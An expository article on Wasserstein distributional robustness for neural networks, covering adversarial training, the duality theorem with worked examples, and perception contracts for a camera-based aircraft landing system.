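# Wasserstein distributional robustness: from adversarial training to average-case guarantees for perception

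## Average performance, adversarial examples and perception contracts

A statistical model, usually a neural network, has Wasserstein distributional robustness if its average error stays below a stated level on every data distribution within a set Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move data points to turn one distribution into the other. The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Distributionally robust optimisation optimises an average under the worst distribution in a set. This is a compromise between stochastic programming, which optimises an average under one known distribution, and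 robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities and prepares for the worst single outcome in a set, which can make its decisions too cautious to be useful. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, applied the Wasserstein version to neural networks and gave a computable upper bound on the worst average loss.

### A camera that finds the runway

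Some airports lack the expensive radio equipment that guides aircraft down in poor visibility. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies AutoLand, a prototype that would use a camera instead. A neural network marks key points of the runway in an image from the camera at the front of the aircraft. A geometric routine called perspective-n-point then estimates the aircraft's position and orientation by comparing the marked pixels with the known positions of the same points on the ground. The controller uses that estimate to steer along a path that starts 2.3 kilometres out and 120 metres up and descends at three degrees. To count as safe, the aircraft has to stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes; if it leaves them, it must break off the landing.

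The network is the least reliable component, because its output depends on light and weather as well as on position. Small errors in the image can also grow before they reach the controller. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz et al., 2025) notes that the geometric step becomes sensitive to small pixel errors at low altitude, where the aircraft has least room to correct. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a collection of runway images, reports that existing work shows landing by vision alone to be technically feasible, but that most of this work relies on proprietary data or on a single simulator. It is therefore unclear how well a good test score on such images predicts performance on the next landing approach.

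### Expected loss

Write a data point as z = (x, y), where x is an image and y its label, here the true pixel positions of the runway corners. The loss ℓ(θ; z) is a non-negative number that measures how wrong a network with parameters θ is on z; the squared distance between predicted and true corners will do. Images and labels come from a reference distribution P0. The expected loss is the average

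E_P0[ℓ(θ; Z)],

where Z is a random draw from P0. Nobody knows P0 itself, so ordinary training minimises the mean loss over a sample, a procedure that goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation.

An average-case guarantee bounds this mean, so that the expected loss is at most B. If B is 1, a set of a thousand images meets the bound when every image has loss 1, but also when 999 images have loss zero and one has loss 1,000. The bound limits how common large errors can be, but it doesn't identify the images on which they occur. For example, a non-negative loss with mean 1 can reach 100 on at most one image in a hundred.

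The gap between typical and average error can be wide. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, ran a runway detector on 1,000 images and recovered the aircraft's position with two different geometric solvers. With one solver, the median relative position error was 6.8%, but a few very large errors raised the mean to 58.6%. Unlike the median, the mean reflects these errors, but it doesn't show when they happen, which a pilot would want to know.

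### Adversarial examples and per-image guarantees

An adversarial example is an input that the network gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from a natural one, often by less than a person can see. An adversary who can alter the image can produce such an input deliberately, but the camera will almost never produce that exact pattern of pixels by chance. The input therefore contributes almost nothing to the expected loss under P0, which makes expected loss a poor way to detect adversarial examples.

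The standard response is to train on the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

minimise over θ: E_P0[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ].

Pointwise adversarial training has an inner and an outer part. The inner part looks for the change δ to an image, of size at most ε, that most increases the loss. The outer part adjusts the network to lower the loss on the changed images. To approximate the inner maximum, the method takes small steps up the gradient of the loss and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. In 2017, a network trained this way on handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy under such attacks was 46%.

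The ideal result is a per-image guarantee that, for a given image x, every permitted change δ leaves the loss below a threshold t, with no probability involved. Theau and Ducoffe define robustness for the landing camera this way, but with physical changes instead of pixel noise. Their pipeline is robust on an image if the position error stays within 1,000 metres for every camera roll and contrast setting in a stated range. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) describes a way to prove such claims by converting a requirement on the estimated pose into a verification problem for a classifier, and lists runway detection as one use.

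Neither a per-image guarantee nor an average-case guarantee implies the other. A per-image guarantee covers one image against every permitted change, so each new image needs its own proof. An average-case guarantee covers future images from the right distribution but allows some bad failures among them. Mądry and colleagues' formula combines the two, because it averages per-image maxima. A value close to zero would mean that almost every image is safe against every permitted change, but at 46% accuracy the value is far from zero.

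Per-image claims are also hard to establish. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Failing to find a damaging change is weak evidence that none exists. When Theau and Ducoffe followed gradients to search for the most harmful camera rotation, they did worse than when they tried rotations at random.

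### Moving one distribution onto another

Distributional robustness keeps the average and lets the adversary alter the distribution. For that one needs a price for turning one distribution into another.

We can describe three runway images by brightness alone, with values 0, 1 and 2 on an arbitrary scale, each with probability one third. On a sunnier day, the three equally likely values are 1, 2 and 3. To measure how far apart the two days are, we compare transport plans. A transport plan specifies where the probability at each old value goes, and we score each move by the square of its length. Here are two plans.

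| Plan | 0 goes to | 1 goes to | 2 goes to | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every image a little | 1 | 2 | 3 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1 |
| Brighten only the darkest | 3 | 1 | 2 | (9 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 3 |

Both plans produce the sunnier day, the first at a cost of 1 and the second at a cost of 3. No other way of pairing old values with new ones has a lower cost, and splitting the probability at a point between several destinations does not lower it either, so the transport cost between the two days is 1. If the cost used plain distance instead of squared distance, both plans would cost 1. Squaring makes one long move cost more than several short ones that cover the same total distance.

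The general definition replaces the two rows of the table with all possible plans. Let c(z, z0) be the transport cost of moving z0 to z. A plan, or coupling, is a joint distribution π of pairs (Z, Z′) whose first member has distribution P and whose second has distribution Q. Kuhn and colleagues picture P and Q as two piles of sand and π as the instructions for shovelling one into the shape of the other. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest instructions:

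W_c(P, Q) = inf over couplings π of E_π[c(Z, Z′)].

When c is the squared Euclidean distance, W_c is an average squared displacement. Kuhn and colleagues, like many others, define the distance as the square root of this quantity. Sinha and colleagues omit the root, which is more convenient for what follows. The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the reference distribution P0 is the set of all P with W_c(P, P0) ≤ ρ. With this c, it permits a root-mean-square displacement of up to √ρ. Sinha and colleagues usually set the cost of changing a label to infinity, so in the landing case the picture may change while the true position of the runway in it stays fixed.

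A distributionally robust guarantee bounds the expected loss over the whole ball:

sup over P with W_c(P, P0) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ B.

The supremum runs over infinitely many distributions, and a duality theorem reduces it to a penalty on each example.

The budget ρ limits the average squared displacement, so this adversary can move some images much farther than a pointwise adversary can. Suppose the reference distribution consists of 10,000 equally likely images and ρ is 0.01. The adversary may move every image by 0.1, or it may leave 9,999 of them alone and move the last one by 10, because 10² / 10,000 is also 0.01. Pointwise training with ε = 0.1 excludes the second case. To express the pointwise restriction in terms of transport, one has to limit the largest displacement in a plan instead of the mean, a variant that *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust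 Optimization* (2022) calls type-∞.

The f-divergences are the main alternative to Wasserstein distance for defining a ball around a distribution. An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities at each point. If an image has probability zero in the data, the common versions (Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared) are infinite for any distribution that gives it positive probability. Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability has to move from the data, so a Wasserstein ball includes distributions made up of new images, as long as those images are close enough to ones in the data.

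Total variation and the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called Burg entropy, do admit unseen points unless one explicitly forbids it, as much of the literature does. But they ignore the distance between images, so moving probability to a slightly brighter runway counts the same as moving it to a screen of random noise. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate the problem by comparing the grey-level histograms of a photograph, a low-contrast copy and a version too dark to make out. Measured from the low-contrast copy, the true photograph has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 5.05 and the dark one 2.33, so any ball around the copy that contains the true photograph also contains the dark one. The Wasserstein distances, computed with plain rather than squared distance, are 30.7 and 84.0, which rank the true photograph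 as closer, as a person would.

### Perception contracts

None of this yet concerns an aircraft. The network's output goes to a controller, the controller moves the aircraft, and the new position determines the next image. Let s be the true state of the aircraft and e the environment, such as the angle of the sun. Let h(s, e) be the output of the whole perception pipeline, g the controller and f the physics. Then, as Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write it in their own symbols,

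s_{t+1} = f(s_t, g(h(s_t, e))).

Engineers have good methods for proving things about f and g. For h they have no specification to prove anything from. A perception contract supplies one. It is a map M that assigns to each true state s a set M(s) of permitted outputs, and it must meet two conditions over a safe region R and a range of environments E:

- Conformance: h(s, e) ∈ M(s) for every s in R and every e in E. The pipeline's output always falls in the permitted set.
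- Correctness: f(s, g(ŷ)) ∈ R for every s in R and every ŷ in M(s). Whatever permitted output the controller receives, the aircraft stays in the safe region.

Conformance and correctness together prove safety one step at a time. If the aircraft starts in R, conformance puts the first output in the permitted set, correctness keeps the aircraft in R, and the same argument applies at the next step. Li and colleagues let the safe region change along the approach to fit the shrinking boxes.

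A larger M(s) makes it easier for the network to conform but harder for the controller to be safe. If M(s) contains every possible output, any network conforms but no controller is safe, and shrinking it to only the true answer makes a sound controller safe but leaves no network that conforms. The earliest contracts, in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), balance the two conditions by fitting the centre of the set to perception data and then shaping the set around it to suit the controller.

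Correctness is a matter for mathematics, but conformance "for every s and e" is out of reach for a network that one can only test. Li and colleagues therefore replace it with a probability,

p = E_D[ 1{h(s, e) ∈ M(s)} ],

where D is a distribution over states and environments and the bracket equals 1 when the output is in the set and 0 when it is not. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, make the same concession for a contract that runs backwards, from an output to a set that should contain the truth. Conformance has thus become an average-case quantity: 1 − p is the expected value of a loss that charges 1 for each output outside its set. It also depends on D. Li and colleagues say openly that their guarantees make sense only if the distribution they sampled from is still the right one when the system is in use. That is a lot to ask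 of weather. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), the distribution of environments is simply unknown.

A bound over a Wasserstein ball would hold for D and every distribution near it, but it would still bound only an average, and the safety argument above needs the output to conform at every step. Li and colleagues' simulated landings produce about 1,000 observations each. If 99% of them conform, about ten per landing do not, and the step-by-step proof fails at the first of these, even though the aircraft may well recover. Certifying such a system therefore requires working out what a bound on average loss over a ball of distributions can guarantee about the control loop.

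## How a ball of distributions becomes a penalty on each example

The duality theorem turns the worst average loss over a Wasserstein ball into the minimum of a function of a single number. Fix the network, so that θ can drop out of the notation, and define the robust surrogate of a data point z0 as

φ_γ(z0) = sup over z of { ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z0) }.

An adversary moves z0 to z, collects the loss there and pays γ for each unit of transport cost. The surrogate is the most the adversary can come away with. The number γ ≥ 0 is the penalty, and a larger γ means a weaker adversary. For every radius ρ > 0,

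sup over P with W_c(P, P0) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(Z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P0[φ_γ(Z)] }.

The left side ranges over every distribution in the ball, but the right side involves only the reference distribution P0, so we can estimate it from a sample, one example at a time.

### Any penalty gives an upper bound

The "≤" half of the theorem has a short proof that needs almost no assumptions. Let γ ≥ 0, and let P be any distribution in the ball.

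1. Because φ_γ is a supremum, every pair of points satisfies ℓ(z) ≤ φ_γ(z0) + γ c(z, z0).
2. Because W_c(P, P0) ≤ ρ, some coupling π of P and P0 has an average cost of at most ρ. (If no coupling attains the infimum, take one with average cost ρ + δ and let δ shrink to zero at the end.)
3. Average the inequality in step 1 over π. Since Z has distribution P and Z0 has distribution P0, this gives E_P[ℓ(Z)] ≤ E_P0[φ_γ(Z0)] + γ E_π[c(Z, Z0)].
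4. Replace the average cost by its limit ρ, which gives E_P[ℓ(Z)] ≤ E_P0[φ_γ(Z0)] + γρ.

P does not appear on the right-hand side of step 4, so the bound holds for every distribution in the ball. It also holds for every γ, including the one that makes it smallest. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) give nearly the same argument in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*. The argument does not require the loss to be smooth or convex.

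A certificate needs only this half, since a poor choice of γ makes the bound looser but still valid. The weak point is step 1, which needs the true supremum. If the search for the best z stops too early, the computed value of φ_γ is too low, and the sum in step 4 may not be a valid upper bound.

### Why the best penalty loses nothing

Strong duality is the claim that the smallest of these upper bounds equals the worst average loss. Without it, one could not tell whether a weak certificate was due to a fragile network or a loose bound. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a short proof that treats the worst average loss as a function L(ρ) of the radius ρ.

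L is concave. If distributions P1 and P2 have transport costs ρ1 and ρ2, an equal mixture of them has transport cost at most (ρ1 + ρ2)/2, and its average loss is the mean of their average losses. When P1 and P2 have the highest average loss allowed within their radii, that mean is (L(ρ1) + L(ρ2))/2, so L at the midpoint of ρ1 and ρ2 is at least this large.

A concave function is the lower envelope of the straight lines that lie above it. A line with slope γ stays above L if its intercept is at least

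b(γ) = sup over ρ of { L(ρ) − γρ } = sup over P of { E_P[ℓ(Z)] − γ W_c(P, P0) },

where the second equality follows from the definition of L. So L(ρ) is the minimum over γ of γρ + b(γ). The expression for b(γ) no longer mentions a ball. The adversary may choose any distribution at all, but has to pay for its distance from P0.

This penalised problem splits into one problem per example. Choosing P and a transport plan means deciding where to send the probability at each z0. The adversary maximises the average of ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z0), and its choice for one z0 does not affect the terms for any other. It can therefore treat each z0 separately, sending its probability to a z that attains the supremum φ_γ(z0) or comes arbitrarily close to it. Hence b(γ) = E_P0[φ_γ(Z)], which completes the proof.

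The splitting step exchanges a supremum and an average, which requires that the best z chosen for each z0 form a rule one can average over. Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality formula holds for all positive radii exactly when this exchange is valid. In the spaces that occur in practice, it is valid for any measurable loss and cost, as long as the average loss under P0 is not minus infinity. The formula can fail at radius zero. Suppose P0 puts all its probability on zero, and the loss is 0 at zero and 1 everywhere else. At radius zero the average loss is 0, but at any positive radius the adversary can move all the probability slightly off zero and raise the average to 1. The right side of the formula gives 1 even at ρ = 0.

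Earlier versions of the theorem needed more assumptions. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) used plain distance as the transport cost and centred the ball on a sample. For losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions, they reduced the problem to a finite convex programme that standard software can solve. Neural network losses rarely have that form. Blanchet and Murthy, who wanted bounds on quantities such as an insurer's probability of ruin, allowed any reference distribution and a wide class of costs, provided that the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Within days, Gao and Kleywegt independently published a very similar theorem for costs that are powers of a distance. They proved it by constructing distributions arbitrarily close to the worst case. Sinha and colleagues start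 their method for neural networks from a version for continuous losses and costs.

When the reference distribution is a sample of N points and a worst-case distribution exists, Gao and Kleywegt's construction also gives one with at most N + 1 points. Each data point moves as a whole to a maximiser of ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z0), except that one may have to split its probability between two destinations to use up the budget exactly.

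### What the penalty measures

The best γ for a given ρ is the slope of L at ρ, which is the rate at which the worst average loss rises as the ball grows. Because L is concave, this slope falls as ρ increases, so a larger ball goes with a smaller penalty.

Blanchet and Murthy describe the two possible cases. If the best γ is positive, a worst-case distribution uses the entire budget ρ. If the best γ is zero, the budget is already large enough to move all the probability to the highest loss anywhere, so a larger ball would not increase the worst-case expected loss.

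One can also go in the other direction, from a penalty to a radius. Fix γ, let the adversary move each z0 to its best point z*(z0), and call the average transport cost of these moves the achieved radius, ρ̂. The bound at that radius is

γρ̂ + E_P0[φ_γ(Z)] = γρ̂ + E_P0[ℓ(z*(Z))] − γρ̂ = E_P0[ℓ(z*(Z))].

The right side is the average loss of a distribution inside the ball of radius ρ̂, so the bound is tight at that radius. No formula gives the γ that corresponds to a chosen ρ for a general network, so it is much easier to fix γ and compute the radius afterwards.

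### A worked example

Let the data be single numbers with a standard normal distribution, P0 = N(0, 1). Let the loss be ℓ(z) = z², the cost c(z, z0) = (z − z0)², and ρ = 0.04, which permits a root-mean-square displacement of up to 0.2. Without an adversary, the average loss is 1.

To find the surrogate, maximise z² − γ(z − z0)² over z. If γ is less than 1, the loss grows faster than the penalty and the supremum is infinite. At γ = 1 it is infinite for every z0 except zero. For γ > 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

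z*(z0) = γ z0 / (γ − 1) and φ_γ(z0) = γ z0² / (γ − 1).

The average of z0² is 1, so the bound is γρ + γ/(γ − 1). Its derivative with respect to γ is ρ − 1/(γ − 1)², which is zero at γ = 1 + 1/√ρ. For ρ = 0.04, the minimum is at γ = 6, where the bound is 0.24 + 1.2 = 1.44. In general, the minimum is (1 + √ρ)². The table shows the results for other penalties.

| Penalty γ | Average of φ_γ | Bound at ρ = 0.04 | Achieved radius | Worst average loss at the achieved radius |
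|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.08 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.04 | 1.44 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.54 | 0.01 | 1.21 |

Every row gives a valid bound for the ball of radius 0.04, and γ = 6 gives the lowest. At γ = 6 the adversary multiplies every point by 6/5 = 1.2. The new distribution is normal with variance 1.44, and the average squared displacement is 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, which equals the budget.

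The triangle inequality confirms the answer without duality. The root-mean-square size of the data is 1, and adding displacements whose root-mean-square size is 0.2 can raise it to at most 1.2. The slope is also correct, since the derivative of (1 + √ρ)² is 1 + 1/√ρ, which is 6 at ρ = 0.04. Enlarging the ball from ρ = 0.040 to 0.041 would therefore raise the worst average loss by about 0.006.

### The same ball in other conventions

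Published values of ρ and γ are easy to misread because authors define the distance and the cost differently. In the worked example, the radius and penalty for a single worst-case distribution can be written in at least three ways.

| Convention | Radius | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance as cost, limit on the average cost | 0.04 | 6 |
| Half the squared distance as cost, limit on the average cost | 0.02 | 12 |
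| Limit on the square root of the average squared distance | 0.2 | 6, multiplied by 0.2² in the bound |

Gao and Kleywegt limit the root and call that limit θ, so for order p the term in their dual is γθ^p. Reading θ = 0.2 as a limit on the average squared distance gives a worst loss of (1 + √0.2)² ≈ 2.09 instead of the correct 1.44. Reading 0.04, the limit on the average squared distance, as a limit on the root-mean-square distance gives 1.04² ≈ 1.08.

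The factor one half matters for the theory of Sinha and colleagues. They assume that the cost is 1-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as half the squared distance. They then require γ to be at least L_z, the largest rate at which the gradient of the loss can change as z moves, because this makes the search for the best z a concave problem. For z² that rate is 2. With half the squared distance as cost, the example needs γ above 2 for a finite surrogate. With the full squared distance it needs only γ above 1, so the condition γ ≥ L_z is still sufficient but twice as strict as necessary. If γ = 12 were copied from the half-squared convention to the full squared distance, the achieved radius in the example would be 1/121, or about 0.008, instead of the intended 0.04.

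### A shared budget is stronger than a fixed limit

Pointwise adversarial training limits each move separately. In the worked example, suppose that every point may move by at most ε = 0.2. The worst move is always outwards, so the average loss is

E[(|Z| + 0.2)²] = 1 + 0.4 × E|Z| + 0.04 ≈ 1.36,

because the average of |Z| is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Both adversaries have a root-mean-square displacement of 0.2, yet the distributional one reaches 1.44.

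The difference lies in how the two adversaries distribute their moves. Moving a point outwards from distance |z| by an amount t raises its loss by 2|z|t + t². The average of t² is 0.04 for both adversaries, so the whole gap comes from the term 2|z|t, which is larger for points farther from zero. The distributional adversary therefore moves points near zero less and points in the tails more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice is to make t proportional to |z|, so a point at 0.1 moves by only 0.02 and a point at 2 moves by 0.4. This raises the average of 2|z|t from about 0.32 to 0.4.

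The gap can be far wider when the loss is discontinuous. Suppose the loss is 1 on a set A of failures and 0 elsewhere, so that the average loss is the probability of failure. Moving a point z0 into A increases the penalized loss only if the transport cost c(z0, A) is below 1/γ, and Blanchet and Murthy derive the surrogate φ_γ(z0) = max{0, 1 − γ c(z0, A)}. They also show that, at the optimal γ, the worst-case probability of failure equals the probability under P0 of lying within transport cost 1/γ of A, provided the distribution of c(z0, A) has no point mass at 1/γ.

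The same normal data and radius of 0.04 illustrate this, with failure defined as z ≥ 2. Under P0 the probability of failure is 2.3%. If each point may move by at most 0.2, the 3.6% of points above 1.8 can fail. The distributional adversary instead moves every point between about 1.10 and 2 to exactly 2 and leaves the rest where they are. These moves use up the full radius and make 13.5% of the points fail. Some points move by almost 0.9, more than four times the pointwise limit. For a loss of this kind, the certified failure rate over a Wasserstein ball can look alarmingly high even for a network that resists every small change to almost every image.

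Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved in 2017 that the distributional adversary is always at least as strong as the pointwise one. Let the cost be the p-th power of a distance, where p is the order of the Wasserstein distance, and let the ball contain all distributions for which the p-th root of the average cost is at most ε. If every point moves to the worst place within ε of it, the average cost is at most ε^p, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball. The worst distribution in the ball is at least as bad as this one, so a network's loss against the pointwise adversary is never higher than its loss against the distributional one.

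At order infinity, the root of the average becomes the largest displacement, and the two adversaries coincide. If each point moves by at most ε, its final loss is at most the highest loss within ε of where it started, so the inequality also holds in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues prove the equality for any transport cost that is continuous and finite. They also show that it can fail without continuity, using a cost with a jump that lets each point reach a high-loss region under any limit above 101, but not at 101 itself. With a limit of 101, the worst average loss over distributions is 1, while the pointwise value is 0.

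Between these extremes, a lower order gives a larger ball and a stronger adversary. A higher order penalises long moves more heavily, which pushes the adversary towards moving every example the same distance. When Staib and Jegelka trained networks on handwritten digits with ε = 0.1 and orders 2, 3, 4 and 7, the displacements of individual images clustered more tightly around 0.1 as the order rose. The distinction also applies to attacks on trained networks. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) develops attacks with a budget shared across examples, as well as the classical pointwise kind.

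### When the two problems coincide

Linear regression shows precisely where the difference between the adversaries comes from. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study a model that predicts y from an input x by a weighted sum with coefficients β, under squared loss. For n examples with prediction errors r_1, …, r_n and any order p from 2 to infinity, they prove that the worst average loss over a ball of size δ equals

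max over t_1, …, t_n ≥ 0 of (1/n) Σ (|r_i| + t_i ‖β‖_*)², subject to (1/n) Σ t_i^p ≤ δ^p.

Here t_i is the distance by which example i moves, and ‖β‖_*, the dual norm of the coefficients, measures how much the prediction can change per unit of movement. Distributional robustness is thus adversarial training in which the examples share one budget. At order infinity the constraint becomes t_i ≤ δ for every example, which is the pointwise problem. At order 2 the maximum has a closed form,

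( √((1/n) Σ r_i²) + δ ‖β‖_* )².

If the root-mean-square error is 1, the dual norm is 1 and δ is 0.2, this is 1.44, as in the worked example.

The formula is exact, but for general losses a small discrepancy remains because the worst-case distribution may have to split a data point. Staib and Jegelka bound this discrepancy by L_x D/n, where L_x limits how fast the loss can change with the input and D is the largest displacement of a single point. The discrepancy vanishes as the sample size n grows.

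In this formula, a shared budget helps the adversary only when the errors r_i differ in size. If they are all the same size, the adversary's best choice is to set every t_i to δ, and a finite order gives the same worst loss as the pointwise limit. Stefansson and colleagues find two situations in which the fitted models also agree. With more coefficients than examples and a small enough radius, the solution at every order fits the data exactly with the smallest possible dual norm, so all errors are zero. With a large enough radius, the solution sets all coefficients to zero, so moving the inputs has no effect even if the errors differ. At intermediate radii, the order can change the fitted model.

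### TRADES and MART in the same form

TRADES and MART are two widely used variants of pointwise adversarial training for classifiers. TRADES minimises the ordinary loss on a clean image x plus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions on x and on an altered image x′. MART also weights that divergence by one minus the probability that the network assigns to the true label, which gives more influence to images the network handles badly. The duality theorem as stated doesn't cover either objective, because both compare the altered image with the original, while the theorem's loss ℓ(z) depends only on the altered point.

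Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, solve this by carrying a spare copy of the image. They replace each example (x, y) with the triple (x, x, y) and define the cost of moving it to (x′, x″, y′) as

c(x′, x) + ∞ · c(x″, x) + ∞ · 1{y′ ≠ y}.

The first copy can move at the usual price, while the second copy and the label have to stay where they are. A loss g can now compare the moved copy with the fixed one, and the dual becomes

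min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P0[ sup over x′ of { g(x′, x, y) − γ c(x′, x) } ] }.

Different choices of g give distributional versions of TRADES, MART and the standard method of Mądry and colleagues.

To recover the original pointwise methods, Bui and colleagues make the cost infinite for any move that would cost more than ε, and set the radius to ε. Every remaining move costs at most ε, so the average cost always stays within the radius. The adversary can therefore take the worst x′ within ε for each image. In the dual, γ goes to zero, but moves beyond ε remain forbidden.

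This makes the pointwise methods special cases only in a rather weak sense, since writing the limit into the cost would turn any pointwise problem into a distributional one. The reformulation is more useful as a starting point for relaxing the limit. For training, Bui and colleagues replace the infinite barrier at ε with a steep slope and adjust γ as they go, which lets altered images move slightly past ε. Their treatment of MART also assumes that the adversary maximises the divergence plus the ordinary loss, whereas the original MART generates its altered images by maximising cross-entropy alone.

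Infinite costs also fall outside the theorem of Blanchet and Murthy, which assumes a finite cost. Bui and colleagues prove the duality separately for their cost. The proof by Zhang and colleagues allows infinite costs.

### Choosing the cost

The theorem applies to so many costs that it gives little guidance on which one to use, and the choice determines what the guarantee means. The first requirement is that the cost grow at least as fast as the loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with squared loss and plain distance as the cost, where all the data sit at zero. The adversary moves a small share of the probability, ρ/t, to distance t. The transport cost is exactly ρ for any t, but the average loss is (ρ/t) × t² = ρt, which grows without limit as t increases, so the worst average loss is infinite for every positive radius. With squared distance as the cost, the same loss gave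 1.44.

Gao and Kleywegt turn this into a rule for the order, which must be high enough that the loss does not grow faster than the transport cost far from the data. For squared loss the lowest such order is 2, so Stefansson and colleagues start there. Pixel values are bounded, so the worst loss on images usually stays finite whatever the order. With a low order, though, the worst case still tends to move a few images far rather than many images slightly, and the bound may reflect a handful of images that no longer resemble a runway.

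The penalty also depends on the norm used to measure how far an example moves. If the norm is the largest change to any single input, the adversary can change every input by that amount without moving the example any farther. A linear prediction can then change by the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients for each unit of distance. At order 2, minimising the worst-case loss with this norm is equivalent to the square-root Lasso, a standard regression method that penalises that sum and tends to set many coefficients to zero. With Euclidean distance, the penalty is on the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector instead.

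The cost also determines which parts of the data the adversary can change. Sinha and colleagues point out that making changes outside a small region of the image infinitely costly confines the adversary to that region. For a landing camera, that region could represent a dirty patch on the lens. The cost of changing a label is usually infinite, which has a more drastic effect.

### Label frequencies cannot change

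Suppose the transport cost between two examples is infinite whenever their labels differ. If a distribution P is at a finite distance from P0, some coupling of the two has a finite average cost, so pairs with different labels must have probability zero in it. The labels therefore have the same distribution under P and P0. Any distribution with different label frequencies is infinitely far from P0 and lies outside every ball of finite radius around it.

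If 10% of the reference images show a pedestrian, no radius will cover a street where 11% of images do, even if each image looks ordinary. In the landing case, a week of crosswind that puts more approaches left of the centre line changes the distribution of the runway corners' true positions, so the guarantee no longer covers the data.

The same thing happens between a sample and the distribution it came from. A thousand runway images contain at most a thousand different sets of corner positions, while the true positions vary continuously, so the true distribution is infinitely far from the empirical one. No ball of finite radius around the empirical distribution contains the true one, so enlarging the ball cannot extend a guarantee from the sample to the population.

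If changing a label added only a finite amount κ to the transport cost, the ball would again include distributions with new class frequencies. A budget of ρ would let the adversary relabel up to a share ρ/κ of the data. But the adversary could then also put a wrong label on an unaltered image. A network that classifies the image correctly would have a high loss on it, so the bound would rise for a reason unrelated to any weakness of the network. When there are only a few classes and the new frequencies are known, it is simpler to reweight the reference data to match them and compute the bound for a ball centred on the reweighted data.

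## Training with a transport penalty

For a fixed penalty γ, the duality theorem leaves a training problem that differs from the ordinary one only in its loss function. The robust surrogate, which is the highest penalised loss (loss minus γ times transport cost) within the adversary's reach, replaces the ordinary loss:

minimise over θ: E_P0[φ_γ(θ; Z)].

The term γρ does not depend on θ, so it does not affect training. Sinha and colleagues fix γ instead of the radius because this makes the problem much easier to solve.

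### One round of the algorithm

Penalised adversarial training repeats three steps. Here t counts the rounds and the cost is squared Euclidean distance.

1. Draw an example z_t from the training data.
2. Starting from z = z_t, climb the penalised loss by repeating z ← z + η[∇_z ℓ(θ_t; z) − 2γ(z − z_t)], where η is a small step size. Stop when z is close to the maximum and call the result ẑ_t.
3. Update the weights using the ordinary loss at the point reached: θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α_t ∇_θ ℓ(θ_t; ẑ_t), where α_t is the learning rate.

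In step 2, the first term in the brackets moves the image towards higher loss, and the second pulls it back towards the original in proportion to the distance. The label stays fixed. The pointwise method of Mądry and colleagues uses a fixed limit on the distance instead of this pull.

Step 3 holds ẑ_t fixed when computing the gradient, although ẑ_t depends on the weights θ. At a maximum, a small shift in z does not change the penalised loss to first order, so this dependence does not affect the gradient. Because the penalty term does not contain θ, the gradient of φ_γ is then the gradient of ℓ with ẑ_t held fixed, provided that the maximum is unique and the climb has found it. If the climb stops on a lower peak, the update no longer follows the gradient of φ_γ.

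Sinha and colleagues used 15 gradient ascent steps per example. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods of the time.

### Why a large penalty makes the climb easy

Gradient ascent reliably finds the maximum of a function with a single peak. A neural network's loss, as a function of the image, usually has many peaks, but the penalty adds downward curvature. Let L_z again be the maximum rate of change of the gradient ∇_z ℓ as z moves. In any direction, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most L_z, while the penalty curves downwards at a rate of exactly 2γ. If γ is greater than L_z/2, the downward curvature is larger everywhere, so the penalised loss is strongly concave. It then has one maximum, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size converges to it at a geometric rate.

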